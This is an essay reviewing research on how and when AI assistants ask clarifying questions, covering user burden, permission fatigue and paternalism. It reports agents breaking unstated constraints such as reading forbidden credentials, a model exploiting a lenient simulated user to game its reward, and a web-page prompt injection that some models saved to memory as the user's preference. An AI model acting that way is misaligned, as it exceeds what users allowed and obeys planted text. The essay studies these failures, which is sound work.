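Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points, but they cut compliance by 73.0. Part of that fall comes from the scoring, which holds agents to missing constraints that nobody told them about. The ambiguous version is a fairer test, since the request mentions a restriction but doesn't make clear what it covers. Agents still broke the constraints in more than half of those runs.

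The user is much less likely to notice a broken constraint than an unclear goal. If the goal is unclear, the agent often stops to ask or fails to finish, so the user can see that something is wrong. A broken constraint may not be visible in the result. In the directory task, an agent can set every permission correctly after reading credentials it should not have opened, and the user could discover this only from the log of its actions. Or suppose Ruth asks her assistant to schedule a call with the new employer but forgets to mention that her manager can see her work calendar. The assistant books the call for the right time but puts it on that calendar, and Ruth doesn't discover this until Monday.

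A missing constraint is also easy for the agent to overlook because, unlike a missing goal, it doesn't force the agent to guess or ask in order to finish the task.

Nobody answered the agents' requests for clarification in these runs. To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked and replaced its result with the average for the same task, model and harness when nothing was missing. On this estimate, success nearly triples when the goal was missing. When constraints were unclear, compliance rises by only 4.5 percentage points, to about 30%, so most violations would remain. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes the user would supply everything missing after one request.

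How often agents asked varied more between harnesses (the software a model runs in) than between models. Agents asked in 26.6% of underspecified runs in a harness called NullClaw, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three. A model's rate of asking is therefore hard to state without naming the harness. Success on fully specified tasks was also a poor guide to performance on underspecified ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded most often when no information was missing, but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models when some was.

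### How CLARITI learns what to ask

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions about a software bug report before a separate agent tries to fix the bug. To measure which information mattered, they first removed details from 700 reports, and the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error information, such as the message a program shows when it crashes, had the strongest association with success, although the ranking is uncertain.

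They also looked at which questions users could answer. A user can usually paste an error message or give a version number, but is unlikely to know the order in which a program runs its internal components.

CLARITI's reward for a set of questions is the average of four scores:

1. the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer
2. the share that are specific to this bug and don't repeat one another
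3. the share that the user can answer, judged by whether the answer appears in the full report
4. how important the requested information is, according to the earlier measurements

The training applies these checks in order, and a set that fails one check earns no reward from later checks. Without this rule, the model could score well on the third check by asking for information the user has already given.

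In a test on 250 reports, the agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs without any questions and 41.6% with the full report. It fixed 35.6% with GPT-5's questions and 36.8% with CLARITI's, a difference of three bugs, so the two were about equally good. But CLARITI used an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

When the researchers dropped the third score from the training, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. They think unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's context with useless material. Even CLARITI's questions could be answered from the full report only 37% of the time.

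### Separate rewards for when and how to ask

A model can ask at the right moment and still ask a useless question. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, therefore reward models separately for deciding when to ask and for asking a useful question. In one of their examples, a user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward, a tax accounting figure, and the table gave it for both 2018 and 2019. A model prompted to clarify asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. A model trained with their method, CIGAsk, asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure.

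The reward for how to ask measures how much the user's reply helps. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply and without it:

reward = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39, before weighting. If the reply only repeats the request, the reward is close to zero.

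The reward for when to ask depends on whether the dataset labels the query ambiguous:

| | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear query | −0.3 | 0 |

On 1,952 test queries about financial tables, CIGAsk asked about 87.3% of the ambiguous ones and 26.0% of the clear ones. When it was trained without the reward for when to ask, these rates fell to 17.1% and 3.6%. Without the reward for how to ask, it still asked about 76.3% of the ambiguous queries, but its answers after asking were less accurate, scoring 0.700 instead of 0.768. An untrained model prompted to decide whether to ask did so more often for clear queries (41.0%) than for ambiguous ones (32.9%).

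Only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so most of CIGAsk's questions would be needless. At its rates, 1,000 queries would produce about 140 questions about ambiguous requests and 218 about clear ones. The reward subtracts the same 0.3 for every missed question, so, like a fixed confidence threshold, it doesn't account for the stakes.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy separate the two skills more completely. One model writes both a possible question and a possible answer, and they train only a chooser that picks between the two. They report that this method settled on the right number of questions more consistently than standard training methods did.

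Rewarding a model for questions that only look good can make agents less successful. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a model to ask questions on behalf of agents handling retail and airline requests. Without questions, the average success rate was 15.4%. It rose to 17.8% when they rewarded each question for how far the answer moved the model towards the user's true goal, but fell to 13.2% when they rewarded questions for quality as rated by another model. These are small differences on 165 tasks.

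When the simulated user was too helpful, it gave away the goal in reply to vague questions, and the model learned to exploit this. Deng and colleagues therefore made the simulated user reveal information only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

### Asking early or late in a long task

An agent preparing a quarterly report might spend 30 steps on the wrong table before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a user's answer loses value as the agent works. In more than 6,000 runs with four models, they used 84 task variants that each lacked some information, and gave the agent that information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps it would normally need.

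They start from the idea that an answer can't undo steps that already depended on the missing information. If six of the first ten steps rested on a wrong idea of the goal, the answer keeps at most 40% of its original value. The table gives the average chance of at least one success in three attempts when the missing information was the goal. MCP-Atlas contains short tasks that use software tools, while SWE-Bench Pro contains code repairs that can take more than a hundred steps.

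| When the agent learns the goal | MCP-Atlas | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| After 10% of the steps | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.46 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal helped little after the first tenth of the task. Other missing inputs, such as which data source to use, became less useful more gradually. Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents should check the goal within their first few steps, and that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The code repairs don't support the second conclusion, because even a very late answer was much better than none. On a third benchmark, of office tasks, agents failed so often that timing made little difference. The case for asking in the first tenth therefore rests mainly on 18 combinations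 of task and model from one benchmark.

The researchers also ran 300 office-task sessions in which agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which is an odd label because every task left something out, though some of the gaps were harmless. GPT-5.2 succeeded less often than Claude (3% of sessions versus 11%), but the two models differ in many other ways, so asking more may not be the reason.

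### Claude Code in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies how people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks became more complex, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous.

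These were the commonest reasons for Claude Code to stop:

- to offer a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to request missing credentials or access (12%)
- to get approval before acting (11%)

The most common reason users interrupted Claude Code was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Perhaps it should have asked about some of these things beforehand. In other cases, as with Ruth's two calls, letting it guess and then correcting it may have been less trouble. The figures don't distinguish between these two kinds of cases.

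By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval for each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That should work fairly well when an agent is visibly pursuing the wrong goal, but it may work less well for the broken constraints in AM-Bench, because a user who no longer reviews every action has fewer chances to catch a forbidden one.

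Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it stops. Claude itself classified the sessions, and the researchers could not check the conversations by hand because of privacy rules. Most of the work was programming, where people can test the result. Approval is the default, so some of the change in habits may just be users adjusting their settings.

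### What the developers' rules leave open

Under Anthropic's rule, Claude should ask only about genuine ambiguity, and under the 2025 Model Spec, the assistant should check its actions for assumptions. Both rules rely on the model to judge when it should ask. GPT-4.1 classified half of all clear questions as ambiguous, and a model with that error rate could not apply Anthropic's rule reliably.

OpenAI's wording works better for missing constraints. "Schedule a call with the new employer" isn't ambiguous, so an assistant that only looks for ambiguity will find none. An assistant that examines its own plan may notice that it is assuming Ruth doesn't mind who sees her calendar. Huang and colleagues similarly recommend that people who build harnesses let agents ask about an unresolved requirement before taking an action that depends on it.

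### Tests with a hidden right answer

Like the tests of REVOIR, nearly all of these tests start with a correct intent that the researchers know and the model isn't given, so they measure clarification rather than reflection. AM-Bench scores agents against the complete version of each task, CLARITI's simulated user takes its answers from the full bug report, and CIGAsk's simulated user has the exact question it is meant to ask.

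In 23% of the ambiguous training conversations in the shopping game, nothing the customer said later narrowed down which item they meant, so Khebour and Krishnaswamy picked one at random as the intended item. Wen and colleagues describe the details in a researcher's final query as information missing from the first query. But the researcher wrote the final query after reading an answer, and may only then have worked out what to ask.

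The Claude Code study doesn't assign users a hidden intent. When Claude Code offers a choice between approaches, some users probably have no preference until they see the options, but the study doesn't record whether they were satisfied with what they chose.

Training on tests like these could even discourage assistants from helping users reflect. Suppose an assistant asks Ruth, who is undecided, which decision she would find harder to live with in a few years. CLARITI's training would count the question as unanswerable, because the answer isn't in any fuller version of her request. CIGAsk's reward would need the correct answer in advance, and Ruth doesn't have one yet.

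## What do questions cost the user, and can asking be paternalistic?

Questions take time and effort to answer, and they interrupt whatever the user is doing. Users who are tired of them may also say anything to make them stop. Experiments with real people give some idea of how large the penalty for asking should be.

### Time and effort

Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, gave paid online workers a product to find in a shop's catalogue. Each participant read a description of the product, which then disappeared, and answered yes-or-no questions about it until they wanted to stop. Each answer took about 7 seconds on average. In one version, the system replaced wrong answers with the right ones, and people answered 11.4 questions per product. In the other, it used their answers uncorrected, and they answered 21, which took more than two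 minutes.

Between 12% and 17% of the answers contradicted the description the participants had just read, and nearly another 10% were "not sure". The mistakes led to more questions. When the system used people's answers as given, 34% said they had stopped because they were tired of answering, compared with 14% when it corrected the answers. Even so, most participants in both versions found the system helpful.

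In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people research topics with a search engine. Some used it without clarifying questions, and others saw a question above the results. For someone planning a trip to Bellevue, Washington, a good question was which Bellevue they meant, and a poor one was what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York. Sessions averaged 67 seconds without questions and about two minutes with several, but times varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant.

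In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), people rated their satisfaction at 3.33 out of 5 when the system asked no questions. The rating was the same in sessions where one good question followed another, but only 2.97 where one poor question followed another. People also found more relevant results, in less time, when the system showed only its good questions. Even middling questions did harm, so an assistant that can't think of a good question may do better to ask nothing.

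### Interruption

A question is also more disruptive at some moments than at others. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication*, by Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, describes the Notification Platform, a Microsoft prototype that used a person's calendar, computer activity, and sounds and images from the room to estimate how busy they were. For each message, the system calculated the benefit of delivering it immediately rather than letting the person find it later, then subtracted the harm of disrupting them. The paper also describes "bounded deferral", in which a device waits for a good moment but delivers the message before a deadline. If Ruth is on the phone at eight and has to answer the employer by midnight, her assistant can wait until she hangs up to ask her.

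The platform took its disruption costs from preferences that users set with sliders, so it doesn't show how much interruptions really cost them.

### Approving without reading

Programming agents ask for permission so often that many users stop reading the requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission prompts, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

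These are self-reports, and people probably overstate how careful they are. Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of prompts, but most of those requests may have been harmless. Users do seem to check requests more carefully when they look dangerous. About 77% said they do this for requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

Asking users to approve an agent's actions only protects them if the prompt makes the danger visible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises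 any code inside the script. Since the reports cover only things that went wrong, we can't use them to estimate how often automatic approval is harmless.

### Is it decision fatigue?

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes this behaviour to decision fatigue, the idea that making many decisions wears people out and makes their later decisions worse. The evidence for decision fatigue is weaker than its popularity suggests. Much of it comes from research on ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited store of energy. A 2016 replication led by Martin Hagger, with more than 2,000 participants across 23 laboratories, found an effect close to zero. Another, led by Kathleen Vohs in 36 laboratories and published in 2021, found a very small effect at best. Both tested self-control rather than long runs of choices, so they undermine the theory but don't rule out that making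 many choices is tiring.

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory is a 2011 study by Shai Danziger and colleagues, which found that Israeli parole judges granted fewer requests as a session went on. Critics replied that prisoners without lawyers, who tend to do worse, usually came last in a session.

Many of the shoppers said they got tired, but the share of wrong answers stayed roughly level throughout a conversation. The most tired people may have left, however. Habituation could explain careless approval just as well. Someone who has seen forty harmless prompts expects the next one to be harmless too. The remedy depends on the cause, because a tired user needs a break, whereas a habituated one needs fewer pointless prompts.

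### Who finds questions hardest

The people in these experiments were well placed to answer. In the web search experiment, 82 of the 89 were native English speakers, and the shoppers were crowd workers with strong records. Seven seconds is probably too low for somebody who reads with difficulty or is looking after a child while answering. The burden makes some people give up. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic* (2017) that complicated forms can stop people from applying for benefits.

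Lack of expertise is a different problem, because more time to think doesn't help a user who, for example, can't tell what a setup script does.

### Would fewer questions get better answers?

Serramia, Criado and Luck (2023), in *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms*, argue for predicting users' preferences so that they have fewer questions to answer. They imagine someone who asks an assistant about the weather, and the weather app requests access to their contacts. The user is in a hurry and agrees, although they would rather not share them. An assistant could instead predict what the user wants from the choices of people with similar known preferences, and act on the prediction when it is confident enough. It would still ask about sensitive matters. Serramia and colleagues expect people to pay attention and answer truthfully because they would be asked less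 often.

They don't test this argument, but it is a serious one for anyone who favours asking. A careless "yes" can be worse evidence of what a person wants than a good guess, and it is more dangerous because the assistant will treat it as permission.

In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve every action. For the second group, a model let some routine actions through without asking. People in the third group first set their own rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading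 private data.

| | User approves every action | Model screens actions | User sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People whose prompts were screened spent about 12 seconds on each one, compared with 8 seconds for people who saw every prompt. This may be because the screened prompts included a larger share of doubtful actions. The extra time didn't lead people to block more of those actions.

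The group that set rules did worst. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were shown, whereas people who saw every action approved 40%. Yan compared whole designs, so we can't tell what caused the gap, and late recruits all went into the group with rules. Some people may also have wanted what they approved, since a traveller might be glad of insurance they hadn't asked for. The sessions lasted about eleven minutes, which is too short to reproduce the habits that people form over months of prompts. Relief from prompts might do more good over that longer period.

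### Drafts, batches and visible defaults

An assistant can also reduce the burden by replacing questions with something that takes less effort, such as a draft to edit. This is efficient when mistakes are easy to see, such as a wrong start date in a letter to the employer. It works badly when the draft contains a decision the user hasn't made, like Ruth's finished refusal, or when it leaves something out, because then the user has nothing on the page to correct.

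Batching puts several questions into one interruption, but questions often depend on one another. If Ruth declines the job, the assistant has no reason to ask when she could start, yet a list drawn up in advance will include that question anyway. Saving all the questions for the end avoids this, but by then the work is already done. Salerno and colleagues mention an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming things during a task to confirming them all at the end.

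With a visible default, the assistant states what it will assume and carries on unless the user objects. It might tell Ruth that it will book a table for two at half past seven, and she needs to reply only if this is wrong. But if she doesn't reply, she may agree, or she may not have read the message. Serramia and colleagues note that many people on social networks never change their privacy settings, even when the defaults don't suit them.

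An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, propose making defaults easier to challenge. A home assistant could explain that a suggestion comes mostly from other users' habits, or that the user accepted it on the last three workdays, and offer quick corrections such as "only when I am alone". Users could also postpone questions or limit how many they are asked. These proposals have not been tested.

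### When memory answers for the user

An and colleagues also suggest that assistants remember earlier answers and ask again only if the user's preference seems to have changed. Ruth should only have to say once that she signs her letters "Kind regards". But the assistant might wrongly apply a remembered answer to a different question.

Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested this with 100 everyday questions, changing only the information about the user in the assistant's memory. Twenty involved choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. An answer counted as deciding for the user if two AI judges agreed that it picked an option without explaining the tradeoff. When the memory held only the relevant facts about the user, the assistant decided for the user in 0–3% of answers.

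Cahyono then added one line to the memory, saying that the user "prefers short, simple answers". In a separate test, the user asked the assistant to summarise a web page. The page contained an instruction for AI assistants to remember that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. Gemini and DeepSeek saved this as the user's own preference every time.

| Model | Decided for the user: stored preference for short answers | Decided for the user: after reading the web page |
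|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 38% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 10% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 40 answers, so Claude Haiku and GLM differ by only two answers in the first column. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are much too large to be due to chance.

Users who prefer short answers haven't asked the assistant to choose for them. When a user with two young children asked whether to take the train or fly to Edinburgh, Gemini told them to take the train, saying it was better for their carbon footprint and usually easier with children. It could have given one reason for each option just as briefly. Models did better when they first listed what the user needed to know, without looking at the user's profile, and then wrote the short answer. In a harder test, where the memory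 also described the user as anxious and the user asked for a simple reply, this method cut DeepSeek's rate of deciding for the user from 60% to 15% and Claude Haiku's from 40% to zero.

The study also suggests that sparing people effort can leave them less informed. When the memory described the user as anxious and "not good with numbers", three of the five models left out critical facts more often than when it contained irrelevant details. DeepSeek left them out of 18% of answers, compared with 6%. These users might find questions hardest, and a shorter answer could easily seem kind even when it omits facts they need.

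AI models wrote and checked the scenarios, and Cahyono, who is not an expert in their subjects, was the only person to review them. The study doesn't show that people made worse decisions as a result.

### Sunstein's argument against forced choice

Ruth's present wish may be not to choose. Asking her to choose would then go against that wish, even though asking seemed to protect her from paternalism by respecting it. Sunstein gives the example of a taxi driver who asks which route you would like to take to the airport. Many passengers would rather the driver decided, and for them the question is a small mental burden. People may also prefer not to choose because they are busy, lack information, fear regret or don't want to be responsible for a bad result.

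His argument goes like this:

1. Some people would rather not choose, and have said so or would say so if asked.
2. An institution that makes them choose overrides that preference.
3. It does so because it believes that choosing is good for them.
4. Overriding people's wishes for their own good is paternalism, even when the thing forced on them is a choice.

The argument depends on the third step. An assistant that asks for a travel date because it can't book a ticket without one burdens the user but isn't paternalistic. The charge of paternalism applies when the assistant could go ahead, the user wants it to, and it insists on an answer on the grounds that people ought to make their own decisions.

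Sunstein thinks that forcing people to choose may be justified if the burden is small, it doesn't cause more mistakes, and people need to learn or to develop their own preferences. In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014), he says the answer depends largely on how burdensome the decision is and how much harm mistakes would do. He also reports that most people surveyed rejected "predictive shopping", in which a seller uses people's past choices to shop for them. They preferred to choose for themselves, so an assistant shouldn't assume that its user wants to be spared the choice.

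### "Just pick one"

Suppose Ruth asks for somewhere to eat on Friday, gets three suggestions and types "just pick one". She has explicitly chosen not to choose, and the worst likely outcome is a dull meal. If the assistant asks whether she is in the mood for Thai or Italian, it ignores what she just said. It should pick a restaurant, make a booking she can cancel and tell her where it is. It can still ask whether any of her guests has a nut allergy if it doesn't know, since she only left the choice of restaurant to the assistant.

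Now suppose she has to choose between two treatments for a serious illness. They offer similar chances of recovery, but one is an operation that would keep her off work for two months, and the other is a year of tablets that would make her tired. She is frightened, and again she types "just pick one".

Ruth has better reasons for not wanting to choose now than she had at dinner. In *Behaviorally Informed Health Policy?* (2015), Sunstein argues that patients under stress may prefer a default or a strong suggestion, and that insisting they choose can override the autonomy it is meant to respect. In *Active Choosing or Default Rules?* (2014), he suggests that unfamiliar and difficult matters favour a default, while differences between people's situations favour active choice. Both considerations apply to Ruth. Her treatment is unfamiliar, but the better option depends on her job, her savings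 and how she feels about surgery, and she can't undo an operation.

Sunstein's argument therefore gives the assistant a reason not to press Ruth, but it doesn't show that the assistant would choose well in her place. He recommends simplified active choosing, in which a doctor asks patients whether they want to choose between treatments or rely on the standard approach. The assistant could tell Ruth in a sentence how the two treatments differ, then ask whether she wants to go through them or would rather get her doctor's recommendation. If she prefers the recommendation, the assistant can help her write to the doctor.

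### Questions the user can decline

One reply to Sunstein is that a question Ruth can ignore hardly interferes with her liberty or autonomy, and Dworkin's definition of paternalism requires such interference. Sunstein accepts most of this. He calls optional choosing a form of paternalism that preserves liberty, and says that the usual objections to paternalism are weaker against it. The remaining burden on Ruth is mainly reading the question and deciding whether to answer.

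But a permission prompt that stops all work until somebody clicks on it is compulsory in practice, even if the user may answer "no". Sunstein notes that any system of active choosing needs a rule for people who decline to choose. An assistant can state this rule when it asks, for instance by saying it will book the nearest of the three restaurants if Ruth doesn't reply. If it can't continue without an answer, as with the job offer, it should say so and leave the letter unwritten.

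The assistant should also accept a refusal. If Ruth says she doesn't want to discuss the treatments tonight, rewording the question and asking again makes an optional question compulsory. The assistant shouldn't store her reply as a general preference for not being asked, either. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may only reflect fatigue. A refusal late in the evening may reflect fatigue too. People who want to skip one question rarely want to skip the rest. When Yan's participants could settle matters in advance, 31 of the 35 kept "ask" for at least three of the four kinds of action.

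## Do people have considered wishes before they are asked?

Even a quick, optional question assumes that the user has an answer. Many psychologists think that people often don't have one yet, and instead construct their preferences while being asked or while choosing. If Ruth's preference about the job is like this, there is no finished wish for her assistant to predict or ask about.

### Archaeology and architecture

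Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) begins with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the research supports the third umpire's view, that people form their preferences when asked, for choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, careers and surgical treatments.

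According to *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012), nobody can know what they want in every possible situation, so people have to work out specific preferences from more basic values. Ruth has cared about Tom and her work for years, but that doesn't give her a view on this offer.

In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) compare measuring such preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, because the person asking helps to build values instead of uncovering values that already exist. They propose a "building code" of guidelines for avoiding faults in this process. Values clarification, which doctors use to help patients work out what matters to them, also helps people construct their values.

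### Two bets in Las Vegas

The main evidence for constructed preferences is the preference reversal, in which people rank the same options differently depending on how someone asks. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic demonstrated one on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, in a study published in 1973. They offered gamblers pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

| | Win | Lose |
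|---|---|---|
| P bet | 11/12 chance of 12 chips | 1/12 chance of 24 chips |
| $ bet | 2/12 chance of 79 chips | 10/12 chance of 5 chips |

The P bet offers a high chance of a modest win, and the $ bet offers a small chance of a large one. Both are worth 9 chips on average (11/12 × 12 − 1/12 × 24 for the P bet, and 2/12 × 79 − 10/12 × 5 for the $ bet).

Each gambler first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but priced the $ bet higher about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the P bet, 87% asked more for the $ bet, so most of this group preferred one bet when choosing and the other when setting prices.

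This inconsistency can lose people money. Suppose someone prefers the P bet but values it at 8 chips and the $ bet at 14, and will trade at those prices. The experimenter sells them the $ bet for 14 chips, swaps it for the P bet, and buys the P bet back for 8. They have lost 6 chips without playing either bet, and the experimenter can repeat the cycle. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that some people kept to their inconsistent preferences and could be exploited this way.

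The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen possible explanations that would make it irrelevant to economics, including that people behave oddly around psychologists. They paid participants for their decisions, allowed them to say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted.

### Why the question matters

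Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman later investigated what causes reversals. People might have preferences that go round in a circle, or they might judge a bet differently when they price it than when they choose. Circular preferences explained only about 10% of the reversals. In most of the others, people overpriced the $ bet, asking more for it than the amount of cash they would have chosen over it.

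Pricing a bet seems to draw attention to how much it could pay, because both are amounts of money. When Slovic and two colleagues replaced cash with prizes such as a week of free films, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without risk. When people were offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

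The gap can be much larger. In another experiment that Slovic describes, people chose between two road safety programmes, and 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

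An assistant could ask Ruth whether she wants the job or what salary would make it worth moving. She might say no to the job and then name a salary lower than the one on offer. Neither answer would be a mistake, and the assistant would have no obvious reason to treat one as her real preference and the other as a distortion.

Two research teams finally eliminated reversals in experimental markets where people made the same kind of trade repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. Someone who books a flight every week gets some of that practice, but few people consider moving to another city often enough to get it.

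### Misjudging one's own reasons

An assistant might avoid this problem by asking what matters to the user in general and working out the particular choice itself. This works only if people know what drives their choices. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* with 50 people who handle email at work. Each participant saw 15 pairs of invented emails and picked the one in each pair that they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. The emails varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the importance of the sender, and whether the request was routine.

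The effort of replying was the best predictor of which emails people chose, with a correlation of 0.60, while urgency had a correlation of about zero. Yet when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first. Lai and colleagues then compared three simple rules for predicting the choices:

| Rule | Weight on urgency | Weight on effort | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on what people said | 40% | 30% | 57.7% |
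| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Based on what people chose | 0% | 55% | 61.3% |

People may have remembered urgent emails better because these are stressful, or may have thought a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard work.

Lai and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a complete inversion. Participants ranked urgency and effort almost equally, at 2.06 and 2.18 out of 4 on average, and the weights of 40% and 30% exaggerate that difference. The best rule also had an advantage because its weights came from choices made in the same experiment. Urgency could still have mattered despite a correlation of zero, because opposing effects could cancel out in the average. Participants seemed to want help with urgent emails when the request was routine but not when it was new, although this pattern wasn't statistically significant.

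The paper concludes that designers should learn from behaviour rather than from settings pages where users state their preferences. But the "behaviour" it measured was people's answers when asked directly which of two emails they wanted help with. The study therefore gives an assistant a reason to distrust general explanations, such as "I mostly need help when I'm in a rush", but no reason to stop asking about specific emails.

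People can even explain choices they never made. In *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), researchers asked supermarket shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the samples, then asked the shoppers to taste their choice again and say why they preferred it. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. So if an assistant records a user's answer and asks her to explain it, a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the assistant recorded the answer correctly. She would be much more likely to notice a mistake about a job than one about jam, though.

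### Does analysing reasons make judgments worse?

Reflection support usually involves asking people for their reasons. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) found that this can have a bad effect. In their first experiment, 49 students tasted five strawberry jams that experts had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th (Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel). Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject.

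The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports that the ratings of students who hadn't analysed their reasons correlated at 0.55 with the experts' rankings, compared with only 0.11 for students who had. In the second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every feature of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

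Wilson and Schooler think people who look for reasons may settle on ones that are easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and base their judgment on those. They think people who go through every feature may find something good and bad in each option, so the options begin to look alike. Ruth could run into either problem. Salary is easier to describe than the feeling of living with Tom in a place they both know, and a long list of pros and cons could leave her more undecided.

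But expert opinion is an odd standard for a considered wish, because a student who prefers the 45th-ranked jam isn't mistaken about what they like. The MIT Press Reader article adds that students who gave reasons rated the jams consistently with those reasons, and that most had to taste all five jams before giving them, so their memories of the flavours may have blurred. In an early version, five students gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

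A later experiment by Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used a better standard, whether people were happy with their own choice. As *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* summarises it, people who deliberated before choosing a poster to put up at home were less satisfied with it a few weeks later than those who had not. Wilson and colleagues concede that thinking about reasons might make people's attitudes better informed and less impulsive, but argue that the change can still do harm because people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences. However, Ruth needs to read the terms of a job offer, whereas a poster only has to please its owner.

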